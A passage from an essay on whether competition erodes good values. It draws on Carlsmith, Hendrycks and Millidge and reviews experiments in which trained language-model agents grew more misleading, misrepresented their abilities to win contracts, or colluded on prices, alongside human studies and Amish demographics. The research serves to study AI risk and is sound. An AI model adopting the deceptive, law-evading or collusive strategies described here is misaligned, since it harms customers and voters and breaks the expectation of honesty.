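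This matters because Carlsmith is confident that human labour will not be competitive once machines can do everything people do. He qualifies this slightly in a later podcast interview, ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*. After talking to an economist, he allows that a rich enough world might still find it worthwhile to employ existing people, though not to create more. Even if people lost their jobs, their values could keep their influence as long as machines worked for those values.

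Getting machines to do so also has two kinds of cost. Imagine a company that spends a tenth of its computing power checking that its AI follows instructions, and whose AI also refuses to bribe officials. Better engineering could eliminate the cost of checking, but the company would still lose contracts to rivals that bribe. Carlsmith calls both costs alignment taxes, and he is interested in those that come from the content of the values, such as the lost contracts. He thinks they explain most clearly why the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* remains frightening even if everyone's AI is aligned.

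### Races that someone wants to continue

Some competition makes everybody worse off, which Carlsmith calls a negative-sum dynamic. Two states might each have 100 units of resources and spend 30 on weapons because the other does. The balance of power is the same as if neither had armed, but each has 70 units left instead of 100. Both would sign a treaty if they could trust each other to keep it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this kind of competition because nobody wants it to continue, and better technology may make promises easier to check.

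A power-maximising agent values growth and control of resources for their own sake. If such an agent replaced one of the states, it would value weapons as much as anything else it could own, so by its own reckoning it would have 100 units with or without the treaty. The other state would still be 30 units poorer without the treaty.

In the talk, Carlsmith says that one can't coordinate with such an agent, and compares the attempt to cooperating with a leopard. In ForeCast he makes the weaker, more defensible claim that anyone dealing with such an agent is in a bad bargaining position. In the example, the peaceful state gains 30 units from disarmament, so it could offer some of them to the power-maximising agent, which would be better off by whatever it received. A deal is possible, but only the peaceful state gives up some of its gain to secure it. If the transfer recurs every year, it has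 much the same effect as the competition it was meant to end, because the agent grows faster than the state.

Settling space can be either kind of contest. Hanson's settlers burn resources to reach the next star first, and Carlsmith lists this as a standard case of a race that all the parties would prefer to slow down, which is true if they want the stars for something. But suppose that burning a whole galaxy would make the journey to the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants to fill the universe with gardens, or even with paperclips, would gladly agree to ban this, while an agent that wants only to spread would do it at once. Carlsmith thinks that *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander's essay on the evils of competition, doesn't separate these two situations clearly enough. The distinction is useful because a treaty is enough in the first situation, but in the second the outcome depends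 on who the competitors are.

### How copying can fail

Power-maximising agents are Carlsmith's main example of a rival whose strategy good agents can't copy without loss. He lists six others.

The most familiar handicap is moral constraint. An agent that won't lie, cheat or steal may lose to one that will. A permissive framework already reduces this handicap, and an honest trader loses little by being honest where the courts work. Scruples still put an agent at a disadvantage where the law doesn't reach, as between states at war, and where they go further than the law, as when a firm declines to sell something legal but addictive.

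A winning strategy may also be harmful in itself. If the most efficient regime exploited its workers, an agent that cared about workers could copy it only by causing the suffering it wanted to prevent. Carlsmith thinks the success of liberal societies over the last century or two, in which people often take comfort, is a small sample from which to judge all possible political systems. This seems right, especially since those societies competed while every state depended on human workers and soldiers.

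Good agents may have frail dependants such as humans, who need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures. An agent that wants to keep humans alive has to protect all of these. A war that poisoned the atmosphere would be far less of a problem for a society of machines.

Some agents might not care whether their descendants share their values. A parent who doesn't mind what her children believe saves the effort of bringing them up in her faith, and a mind that doesn't care what its copies want can redesign them more freely. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than others. A creed that offers its followers wealth might gain converts faster than one that requires them to give their wealth away.

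Agents that reflect less may move faster. An agent might adopt a strategy that causes great suffering and never think about that suffering, though it would be horrified if it did. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk applied this to space, where a rush to launch probes would favour whoever spent the least time deciding what the probes were for.

The same commenter raised another danger that hardly depends on competitive strength. Physicists have speculated about vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a lower-energy state and the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. If agents could trigger it deliberately, even one with very few resources could destroy what everyone else had built. A participant in the discussion put the chance that this is feasible at about 40%. Keeping 99% of the universe's resources would be no protection, so the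 argument from 99 groups doesn't apply.

Carlsmith names most of these failures as possibilities without trying to measure them. A questioner pointed out that some of them could hurt bad agents just as much, since an agent with bad aims may have scruples or dependants of its own. Carlsmith conceded that his method is slightly unfair, because he can pick any rival from the whole space of possible values, and it would be astonishing if none had an advantage over good values. But the rivals that good agents actually meet will come from a much smaller set, which he counts as a reason for hope. Even so, selection would favour the rivals that have an advantage, so a set that is small today could grow.

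### What a world of such agents would contain

Some people trust competition because it produced human beings. Bostrom replies that a good trend can stop being good. Carlsmith illustrates this point in ForeCast with a story about three fish. A small fish gives rise to a middle-sized one, which can then give rise to a big one that eats its ancestors. The middle-sized fish can be glad that the process produced it and still want the process to stop there.

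Defenders of competition also appeal to markets, where firms prosper by giving people what they want. But markets satisfy people's wants in proportion to their money, and a market would still work perfectly if its traders were unconscious agents that wanted staples and paperclips.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks his label "locust" makes the future sound worse than it might be, and he came to regret the word because it suggests a pest and an enemy. Real locusts are stupid and shortsighted, and in the long run people are far more competitive. An agent that wants to take over galaxies would probably be extremely intelligent, since it has to build excellent spaceships, solve new problems, and deal with rivals that are doing the same. A questioner doubted this, since a clever agent might find it most efficient to release a mindless blight in each new galaxy. Carlsmith granted that something simple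 could win for a while. He said that competitiveness depends on the environment, as a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

If the winners are intelligent, the things people value might survive to the extent that intelligence requires them. Consciousness is the most hopeful candidate. Perhaps any mind that can model itself and inspect its own thoughts is conscious to some degree, in which case a world of power-maximising agents would contain a great deal of conscious experience. Carlsmith regards this as an open question. Bostrom's "Disneyland without children" assumes that such minds need not be conscious, or at least that minds could lose this self-knowledge without losing efficiency.

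Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, and he is doubtful about beauty too, since some things that work well, such as missiles, are not obviously beautiful. Cooperation would almost certainly survive in some form, because agents that can keep agreements avoid wasteful fights. But agents that cooperate for advantage do so only with those who can help or harm them, which leaves out concern for the weak, one of the things Carlsmith most wants to keep.

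Variety might also last. A universe of paperclips repels people partly because it is the same everywhere, but endless competition could produce something like an ecosystem, with many strategies that keep changing in response to one another. Carlsmith compares such a future to wild nature, which some people love and others regard as mostly suffering. In the interview he adds that intricate machinery stretching across the sky would be little comfort. He would want to know about the minds in charge of it, and whether anyone should care how their lives went.

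Another hope is that very intelligent minds would discover what is good and act on it. Carlsmith, in ForeCast, doubts this even if there are moral truths to discover. Getting mathematics right usually makes an agent more powerful, because science depends on it. But if being wrong about some branch of mathematics were an advantage, strong enough selection would produce minds that were wrong about that branch and brilliant at everything else. Selection could likewise produce minds that know what is good but don't much care about it.

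The main reason not to rely on any of these links is that two qualities that usually go together tend to separate when selection acts strongly on only one of them. The links could still hold if they are necessary. The link between consciousness and self-knowledge may be, but nobody knows.

### An estimate of the loss

Carlsmith doesn't put a number on the danger. The commenter who did so, in the discussion of his talk, thought that the harm depends mostly on whether defence is easier than attack in space. Hanson assumed that defence is easier. The commenter put the chance of this at about 80%, and concluded that doing nothing at all about power-maximising agents would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation:

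expected loss = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that nothing is lost if defence is easier and everything is lost if it isn't. Even with perfect defences, settlers might waste resources racing for unclaimed stars, and with poor defences the good agents might still keep something. The 80% is also a judgment, and the discussion raised a reason to doubt it. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack, so a civilisation that wanted to be safe would have to do without them.

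The figure is a weaker answer to Carlsmith than it seems. It averages a four-in-five chance that things go well with a one-in-five chance of losing everything, and few people would accept that risk for a prize as large as the universe. The commenter agreed that strong precautions would be needed wherever defence is not known to be easier, and nobody currently knows whether it is.

### Could values stop depending on competition?

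Competition may change agents' values only for a limited time. If every agent postpones its own aims as the Eudaimonians do, and ensures that its successors share its values, then no set of values grows faster than another. The values that exist at that point would keep their shares forever.

The weak point is the successors. An agent that cares what they want has to check them, and one that would be content with almost any successor doesn't. Let *g* be the rate at which a careless lineage grows, and *v* the growth that a careful lineage gives up in order to check every new design. Let *d* be the rate at which the careless lineage's members drift away from their founder's values while remaining just as careless. Then

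- the careful lineage grows at *g* − *v*
- the careless lineage as a whole grows at *g*
- the part of it that still holds its founder's values grows at *g* − *d*

If *g* is 5% a year, *v* is 0.5% and *d* is 2%, the careful founder's values spread at 4.5% a year and the careless founder's at 3%. Checking is therefore worthwhile for anyone who wants particular values to last. But the careless lineage as a whole grows faster, at 5%. If the two lineages start equal, the careful one has 27% of the total after 200 years and less than 1% after 1,000. Most of the world then belongs to agents whose values neither founder chose, and selection can continue among them.

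The result depends on *v*. If checking used a thousandth of the resources, the careful lineage would take 200,000 years to fall to 27%. There are several reasons to think checking could come to need very few resources. Software can copy itself exactly, as Shulman's probes do. AI systems may be able to inspect one another's minds, which people can't do with their children. An AI might also keep its goals in a separate component, and could replace everything else without changing that component.

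The last of these assumes a design that today's AI systems don't have. Their aims are spread through the whole system, with no known part that would keep them fixed. Inspection has a mixed record among people, since the societies that police opinion most strictly have not become the most powerful. This may only show that silencing critics weakens a society in other ways. Exact copying is the best of the three arguments, but it doesn't cover redesign. An agent that wants to stay competitive as technology advances has to redesign itself, perhaps radically and often, and showing that a new kind of mind will want the same things is much harder than showing that two files match.

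So the answer probably depends on whether technology has stopped improving. Once it has, careful agents can copy a finished design indefinitely, and Shulman's reasoning applies. Until then, agents that experiment recklessly have an advantage and could transform the population. Carlsmith notes in ForeCast that writers on the far future tend to take it for granted that technology will stop improving, though this is a substantial assumption.

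A single world power might not end the competition either, because its own departments and copies could compete with one another. But it wouldn't be entirely bad if competition kept shaping values. An AI meant to compete ruthlessly for centuries and then serve human wishes would probably fail to keep that aim through endless redesigns, but so would an AI that wanted only paperclips. Some of what successors inherit would survive, just as living things still carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago. In that case, people would do better to create successors they would be happy to see flourish on their own terms than to fix one set of wishes in advance. Carlsmith wouldn't want present values preserved exactly anyway, because he thinks present morality is incoherent and people still have a lot to learn about it.

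Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would require limits on competition, at least from power-maximising agents, although he finds some of the means frightening. The obvious limit is a ban on creating such agents. The ban would leave every other aim open, but it isn't a ground rule, because it would judge agents by what they want. It would also be hard to draft. People who keep accumulating money they have no use for already value growth partly for its own sake, and Carlsmith expects selection to push agents further in that direction in small steps, with no obvious point at which a lawmaker should intervene. The ban would have to work only until values stopped depending on competition, if they ever did. Otherwise, new power-maximising agents would keep emerging from the descendants of harmless ones, and somebody would have to enforce the ban forever.

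## AI agents competing in experiments

Power-maximising agents are still hypothetical, but researchers can already make ordinary AI systems compete and see which ones win. Most of these experiments use language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write messages and follow instructions. The results bear on two opposed predictions about a world with many competing AI systems. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects selection to favour selfish systems. The AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that competition produced human kindness, and thinks it could produce something similar again.

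### Why selfish systems might win

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it tends to spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever its motive. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs fathers more cubs of his own, because the mother is ready to mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long, even though the lion doesn't need to understand this. In the same sense, Hendrycks says, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves somebody without a job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, adds the example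 of AI systems that help people build successors that are more intelligent but happen to be harder to understand.

This definition is so broad that a tractor that replaces farm workers almost fits it, and predicting that cheap machines will spread doesn't require a theory of selection. The more worrying prediction is that systems that deceive people or evade the law will spread faster than systems that don't. Hendrycks argues for this by comparing the limits that companies put on their agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options plus illegal ones. It may seldom use them, but it does better whenever breaking the law would give it an advantage.

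How much an agent gains from having looser limits than its competitor depends on enforcement. Suppose an agent could earn 60 units by breaking a rule, and the fine is 500. If inspectors catch one offence in ten, the expected fine is 50, so the looser agent expects to earn 10 units more than the stricter one. If they catch three in twenty, the expected fine is 75, so the looser agent does best to obey and the two earn the same. Customers may also avoid an agent if they know its limits are loose, in which case the looser limits hurt it.

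Hendrycks also argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions. They will vary, because an army, a bank and a household want different things from them. They will resemble earlier versions, because developers copy, adjust and imitate whatever works. And some versions will spread faster than others. Software, like emulations, can be copied exactly, and its generations can be short. Hendrycks thinks AI systems that modify one another could pass through several generations in minutes.

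Meeting the conditions for selection doesn't determine which traits will win, as Hendrycks's example of web browsers shows. Internet Explorer lost its users because it was slow, unstable and insecure, and Microsoft eventually replaced it with a browser built on the same base as Google's Chrome. This selection served people well because users could tell a bad browser from a good one and switch. Hendrycks notes that developers will copy useful systems but may also copy systems that only appear useful. If he is right, which traits win depends a lot on how well customers can tell the difference.

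### How competition could produce kindness

Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the transcript of a talk he gave in San Diego in December 2025, asks whether harsh competition destroys everything people value. He begins with plankton, which live in a nearly uniform ocean and compete for the same sunlight, yet no single species has replaced the others. One reason is frequency-dependent selection. When a species becomes very common, other species gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks.

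Plankton show only that competition can preserve variety, and Millidge grants that they presumably have no values. Human beings are better evidence for his case. Their ancestors also lived under harsh competition, and he thinks most human values come from it. Affection and friendship hold groups together, and a group can beat people who fight alone. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Play and curiosity help a creature learn. Societies then turned these drives into ideas such as duty, honour and justice, and later into liberalism, which let people with different beliefs work together. Bostrom left open which human traits resemble the protein coat that Spiegelman's RNA lost, and Millidge thinks hardly any of the important ones do.

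He doesn't claim that competition always has this result. He lists six conditions for cooperative values to evolve:

- The agents have roughly equal power, so a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain from trading with one another.
- Cheating is possible, and the agents have ways to detect and punish it.
- They remember how others behaved, and reputations spread.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
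- They have limited computing power, so they need general rules like "thou shalt not steal" and can't work out the best action in every case.

A standard game shows why some of these matter. Two agents meet repeatedly. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates with it again. If *w* is the chance that they will meet again after each encounter, cooperating pays when

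*w* ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = ½

An agent that can cheat a stranger and move on, leaving no reputation behind, faces a *w* near zero and does best to cheat. An agent strong enough to earn 2.9 points even when both cheat loses almost nothing if the other stops cooperating, so it should cooperate only if *w* is above about 0.95. Limited computing power also helps sustain cooperation, because an agent that could always recognise the last meeting would cheat in it.

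Millidge thinks future AI systems may fail several of his conditions. One system may become far stronger than any rival, though not necessarily stronger than all of them together. Two systems that care only about paperclips and staplers have less to trade than two people with many different wants. AI systems may be able to read one another's minds well enough to make cheating impossible, and values that exist to prevent cheating would then have no purpose. A very intelligent system might calculate the best moment to cheat, even if that moment never came. The conditions also depend on agents being separate, but AI systems might merge instead of trading.

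AI systems would probably remember and communicate better than people. Human cheats benefit when others forget, but a machine could remember a betrayal for decades. Millidge therefore expects cooperation to survive more easily than values do, and thinks AI systems might cooperate far more than humans. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to trust generals who might want his throne. An AI ruler could send a copy of itself instead of a general, much like Shulman's superorganisms. The main danger would then be copies that started working for themselves, as cancer cells do in a body.

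### Replies to the talk

Some replies beneath Millidge's transcript raised a worry like Carlsmith's, that cooperation for advantage leaves out the weak. One participant could easily imagine a society of machines with trust, reputations and something like affection, but saw no reason to expect it to extend to humans, or to machines with feelings. The participant added that corporations keep agreements and protect their reputations, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another pointed out that people developed kindness among others of similar power, and that the way they treat other species is not encouraging.

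A longer reply distinguished caring about a friend from cooperating because it is useful. People drop habits that stop being useful, as the commenter did when he grew up and stopped asking his parents to drive him around, or when he switched to a better appointment calendar that someone suggested. An AI system that cooperates out of habit could likewise drop its allies when the situation changes. The commenter argued that humans evolved to care about their friends for their own sake, which lasts better than habit, and that competition among AI systems might produce the behaviour of friendship without that care. Others doubted that human drives were the only possible solution even for an intelligent social animal, and thought evolution could have produced instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

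A reply apparently by Millidge accepts much of this. It says that competition can produce goodness, and did in the human case, but doesn't always, and that cooperation need not involve humans or the kind of values people think of as good.

After this concession, the two predictions conflict less than they seem to. Hendrycks is mainly concerned with how AI systems will treat people, and Millidge with how they will treat one another. Both could be right if AI systems cooperate with one another at people's expense. The predictions still conflict about how AI systems will treat people who might be able to punish them, such as customers, voters and readers.

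### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models to please such people. The title alludes to Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*. El and Zou used two small, openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and made them compete for sales, votes and attention. The experiment went as follows:

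1. A model read a real product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. It wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign speech or a social media post, with instructions to stay faithful to the source.
2. Twenty simulated people read both versions, wrote down their thoughts and chose the one they preferred. A single language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all twenty, using a short biography for each.
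3. El and Zou trained the competing model to produce texts like the one that most of the audience chose, including the reasoning the model had written beforehand. This method is called rejection fine-tuning.
4. In a second version of the training, which El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.
5. The trained model then competed with its untrained self on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles.

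This is selection on a small scale, although no model is eliminated. The messages vary, the audience picks some of them, and training changes each model by reinforcing whatever the chosen messages had in common.

Training usually helped the models win. El and Zou report how far each trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%. With text feedback, Llama's margin was 5.9 percentage points in sales, 4.9 in elections and 2.4 on social media, and Qwen's was 0.5, 3.0 and 7.5. Rejection fine-tuning alone did about as well in sales and slightly worse on average in the other two arenas.

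El and Zou then asked a stronger model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for five kinds of harm. The table shows the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

| Arena | Harm | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
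| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The models' behavior got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, even though they were instructed to be faithful. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. The study's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from about 17 to 49 flagged posts out of 1,024 for Qwen. The abstract also makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing results from different training methods and models. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the gain comes from Llama and the harms from Qwen.

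The word "bargain" suggests that the models gave up honesty in exchange for success, and the evidence for this is mixed. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half, but its sales rose by less than a tenth of a point. Llama won more attention on social media while its disinformation fell. El and Zou report that gains and harms rose together in eight of the ten combinations of model and harm, but each combination includes only an untrained model and two trained versions of it. They don't report whether misleading messages won more often than honest ones, which would show more directly whether dishonesty helped.

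They also repeated the experiment with a different audience, whose members they described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or in the country. The gains were mostly as large or larger. Across both models and both training methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populist language by 19%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%, so winning more often doesn't always require more harm. The increases in misrepresentation and populist language are the most consistent findings, but even these varied between runs.

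The measured harms also depend on how El and Zou defined them. They count a message as disinformation if it contains a number that isn't in the source, so a true statistic from elsewhere counts but a lie with no numbers doesn't. Their test for populism relies on phrases like "take back" or "the system is broken", which an honest candidate might also use. El and Zou checked 100 of the labels by hand and mostly agreed with them, but that is only twenty for each kind of harm, too few to show how often the checker wrongly flags an honest message. That error rate matters when the checker flags only one or two messages in a hundred.

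### What a simulated audience can show

The simulated audience included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor who hates the catchphrase of the character he once played. GPT-4o-mini played these characters, so success with them shows that a model has learned to please GPT-4o-mini in such roles. El and Zou mention that the model may have learned little more than to write in a style GPT-4o-mini likes.

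To test whether the results hold for real people, El and Zou showed volunteers pairs of sales descriptions. People preferred the text from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is close to what the simulation predicted. The statistical test treats the 925 choices as independent, although only 38 people made them, so the result is less certain than reported. It is still good reason to believe that the simulation can predict which pitch people will prefer on first reading. El and Zou ran the human test only for sales and with only one model.

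Simulated customers can't show what happens after the sale. They never receive the product, so they can't discover that the pitch was false, return the goods, write a bad review or warn their friends, and they won't remember who misled them. Rival sellers can't expose the lie either. The experiment therefore leaves out two of Millidge's conditions, memory and the policing of cheats, which makes it a poor test of his prediction. It is a much better test of Hendrycks's, because it reproduces a market in which appearing useful is enough. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the harm.

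They also argue that simulated customers may become realistic, because if people let AI assistants do their shopping, sales agents will be trying to persuade other language models. But an AI assistant could keep records of every seller and check every claim against the manufacturer's specifications, and the simulated customers did neither. Whether sellers would then be more honest depends on how people built the assistants.

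El and Zou give an example of misrepresentation that ordinary fraud rules already cover. The untrained model's pitch for a Garmin watch case did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. Section 5 of the United States Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and El and Zou think the silicone claim could violate it. The quality claim is a grey area, since it may mislead buyers without being demonstrably false.

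Of the five harms, only misrepresentation in sales clearly counts as fraud. One trained model wrote that a candidate was opposing the "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". This is inflammatory, but human politicians make such claims and nobody calls them fraud. Another trained model raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta from the reported 78 to 80. The post was false, but it cheated nobody out of money. OpenAI drew a different line. Its service refused to let El and Zou fine-tune a model on election material, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

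### Cooperation across generations

El and Zou trained single models, while other researchers have let whole populations of agents change over several generations, which is closer to the process Hendrycks and Millidge describe. An early and influential experiment is Vallinder and Hughes (2024), *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Their agents played a donor game, in which one agent can give up some resources to provide a larger benefit to another. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each agent keeps more by not giving. The more successful half of the agents survived each of the ten generations, and new agents received advice from the survivors and wrote their own strategies.

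The outcome depended on which language model the agents used. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that populations built on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. Those built on OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those built on Google's Gemini were the least cooperative, often falling below 60%. All of them had the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain whether cooperation lasted. The agents' initial dispositions, which came from their developers, also mattered. These results give some support to Millidge's advice to make as many AI systems as possible well behaved, so that they can band together against the rest.

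However, the experiment can't show that selection caused the changes. If a language model tends to make advice a little more generous with each rewrite, cooperation will rise even when the surviving agents are no better than the others. The harm is also mild. An agent that refuses to give has kept its own property and lied to nobody, so no rule against fraud applies. A permissive framework allows both generous and stingy populations.

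### Markets that select opposite traits

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added populations without selection to isolate the effect of selection. Each population had twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than those in the donor game. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents had to solve the same arithmetic problem with large numbers, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), without a calculator.

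Each agent competed in one of two markets. Both started agents with 1,000 units and paid them 100 units for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. The other didn't check answers but charged one unit for each token (a piece of text about as long as a short word) that an agent wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent took its place. The new agent's prompt was a slightly altered copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

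In the market with fines, the share of correct answers rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, it fell from 37% to 10%, and the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. The second market did not reward wrong answers. But a model that works through a long multiplication step by step writes more and makes fewer mistakes, so selection for short answers also selected against correct ones.

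Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents how the market worked, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback. So no agent could decide to cut corners, and the change came entirely from which prompts survived. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the agents at the end descended from a single founder. In the populations without selection, where two randomly chosen agents disappeared each round, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though the rise wasn't statistically significant. The rewriting may therefore have favoured longer, more careful prompts, in which case the token market lowered accuracy even though rewriting tended to raise it.

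This is the cleanest experimental example so far of a valued trait disappearing because it costs something. It is also easy to see why, given the prices. In the market with fines, an agent earned on average

100 − 500 × (share of wrong answers)

so it broke even only if at least 80% of its answers were correct, and agents with the initial 37% went bankrupt in about five rounds. In the token market, an agent broke even only if it wrote 100 tokens or fewer. Even at the end, the average agent was losing 60 units a round and would have lasted about 16 rounds, so pressure to write less was still strong.

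One market fined mistakes and the other charged for tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't try a market that did both, but at their prices, accuracy couldn't have survived in one. The accurate agents wrote 443 tokens per answer on average, so they would have lost more than 340 units a round even if they made no mistakes. Someone who wanted correct answers from them would have had to pay at least about 470 units. People keep a valued trait in a market when they can recognise it and are willing to pay for it, and both would have been necessary here.

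Wrong answers alone aren't fraud, which requires deception, and the agents neither knew their answers were wrong nor had any reason to lie. A company that ran such agents would commit fraud if it advertised an arithmetic service it knew to be wrong nine times out of ten, but if it didn't check, it might simply be selling a bad product. The 500-unit fine works more like a warranty, under which a seller compensates the buyer for a faulty product whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. A warranty is still a ground rule, and it would have protected customers here better than a rule against fraud alone.

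Pilgrim and colleagues summarise two other recent experiments that found worse behaviour. In one, Ying and colleagues (2026) let agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions as they went along. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. This is the clearest support for Hendrycks's argument, but it is also a kind of fraud that buyers already sue over. The experiment did not involve selection in Lewontin's sense, because each agent changed itself and none had to disappear.

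In Tian (2026), two sellers took strategic guidance from the same language model and used it to coordinate their prices. Price-fixing is illegal in many countries, but a law against only force, theft and fraud would permit it, because the sellers needn't deceive anyone about what they charge. Tian's result also complicates Millidge's view, because the sellers hurt their customers by cooperating.

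### What competition does to people

Experiments on people are older and more numerous, and their results conflict. In a well-known study, people were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market, but follow-up studies with other designs raised doubts about how far the result held. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tried to settle the matter by inviting teams to design their own experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Of the 95 teams that sent proposals, they chose 50 at random, and 45 delivered working software. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 experiments, about 400 to each, with half of each group competing and half not.

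The designs varied widely. In one, people solved as many puzzles as they could and reported their own scores, and those who competed got an extra 70 pence if they reported solving more than a rival. The difference between reported and true scores measured cheating. In another, people moved sliders on a screen, with a £10 prize for the best of 25 in the competitive version, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, competitors won only symbolic medals, and then everyone could spend a little money to raise or lower what other players received.

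Competition made people behave slightly worse on average. The effect was −0.086 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time. The confidence interval ran from −0.144 to −0.027, so the effect is probably real. However, the half of the designs that the teams rated higher didn't give clear evidence of any effect. Leaving out four designs in which competitors and non-competitors dropped out at different rates reduced the effect to about −0.066.

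Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varied across designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three in ten reasonable designs. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could easily find a clear effect in either direction. The same is probably true of experiments on AI agents, since each uses a single design, and El and Zou found that two of their five harms changed with a new audience.

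Of the 45 designs, 23 measured cheating or deception, such as overstating a score to win a prize, which would usually count as fraud at work. Another 18 measured gifts to charity or generosity to other players, where keeping one's own money breaks no rule. The evidence that the effect of competition differs between these kinds of behaviour is weak. Huber and colleagues also checked whether the effect depended on whether bad behaviour could help someone win, as it could in 26 of the designs. They found no sign that it did, which is surprising if competition harms morals only when behaving morally makes it harder to win, though the study had limited power to detect such differences.

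One of the teams noticed a pattern in its results that could explain why the average effect is so small. The Conversation (2023) reports that people who lost a number-guessing contest became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners didn't change. Perhaps losing, rather than competing itself, makes people dishonest. If so, an economy in which most people earned barely enough to live on, like Hanson's, would make people much less honest than one in which most people prospered. But the team found the pattern in an exploratory analysis, and nobody had replicated it when the article appeared.

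The pooled result is slightly closer to Karl Marx's view that markets bring out the worst in people than to Adam Smith's view that markets civilise them. It covers only the direct effect of a short contest on strangers who met online, and no participant went bankrupt or had a successor. Pilgrim and colleagues found a large change in a population even though its individual members didn't change.

So competition could change a whole population while barely changing any individual, if dishonesty pays. Suppose one agent in a hundred cheats, and cheats produce 10% more copies than honest agents in each round of copying. After about 48 rounds, there would be as many cheats as honest agents. If a round means that a business fails and someone imitates a more successful one, this could take a century or more, and courts and customers would have time to react. Software agents that copy their prompts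 every hour would reach that point in two days.

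## High-fertility communities under liberal law

Human populations grow far more slowly than populations of software agents, but government records of them go back much further. Liberal states let communities with very different birth rates live side by side, mostly let parents raise their children as they choose, and allow adults to join or leave. Two communities have grown especially fast under these rules. The Amish are Protestants in North America who limit their use of modern technology and travel by horse and buggy. The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, accept the authority of rabbis, live largely apart from other Israelis, and regard religious study as a man's highest calling.

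### Current growth

According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, North America had about 421,200 Amish in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. Few outsiders join, so nearly all the growth comes from children. The college's rule of thumb that the population doubles every 20 years slightly overstates its growth. The increase since 2017 implies doubling in 22 years, and last year's 2.5% growth implies 28. These are estimates, and a single year may mislead.

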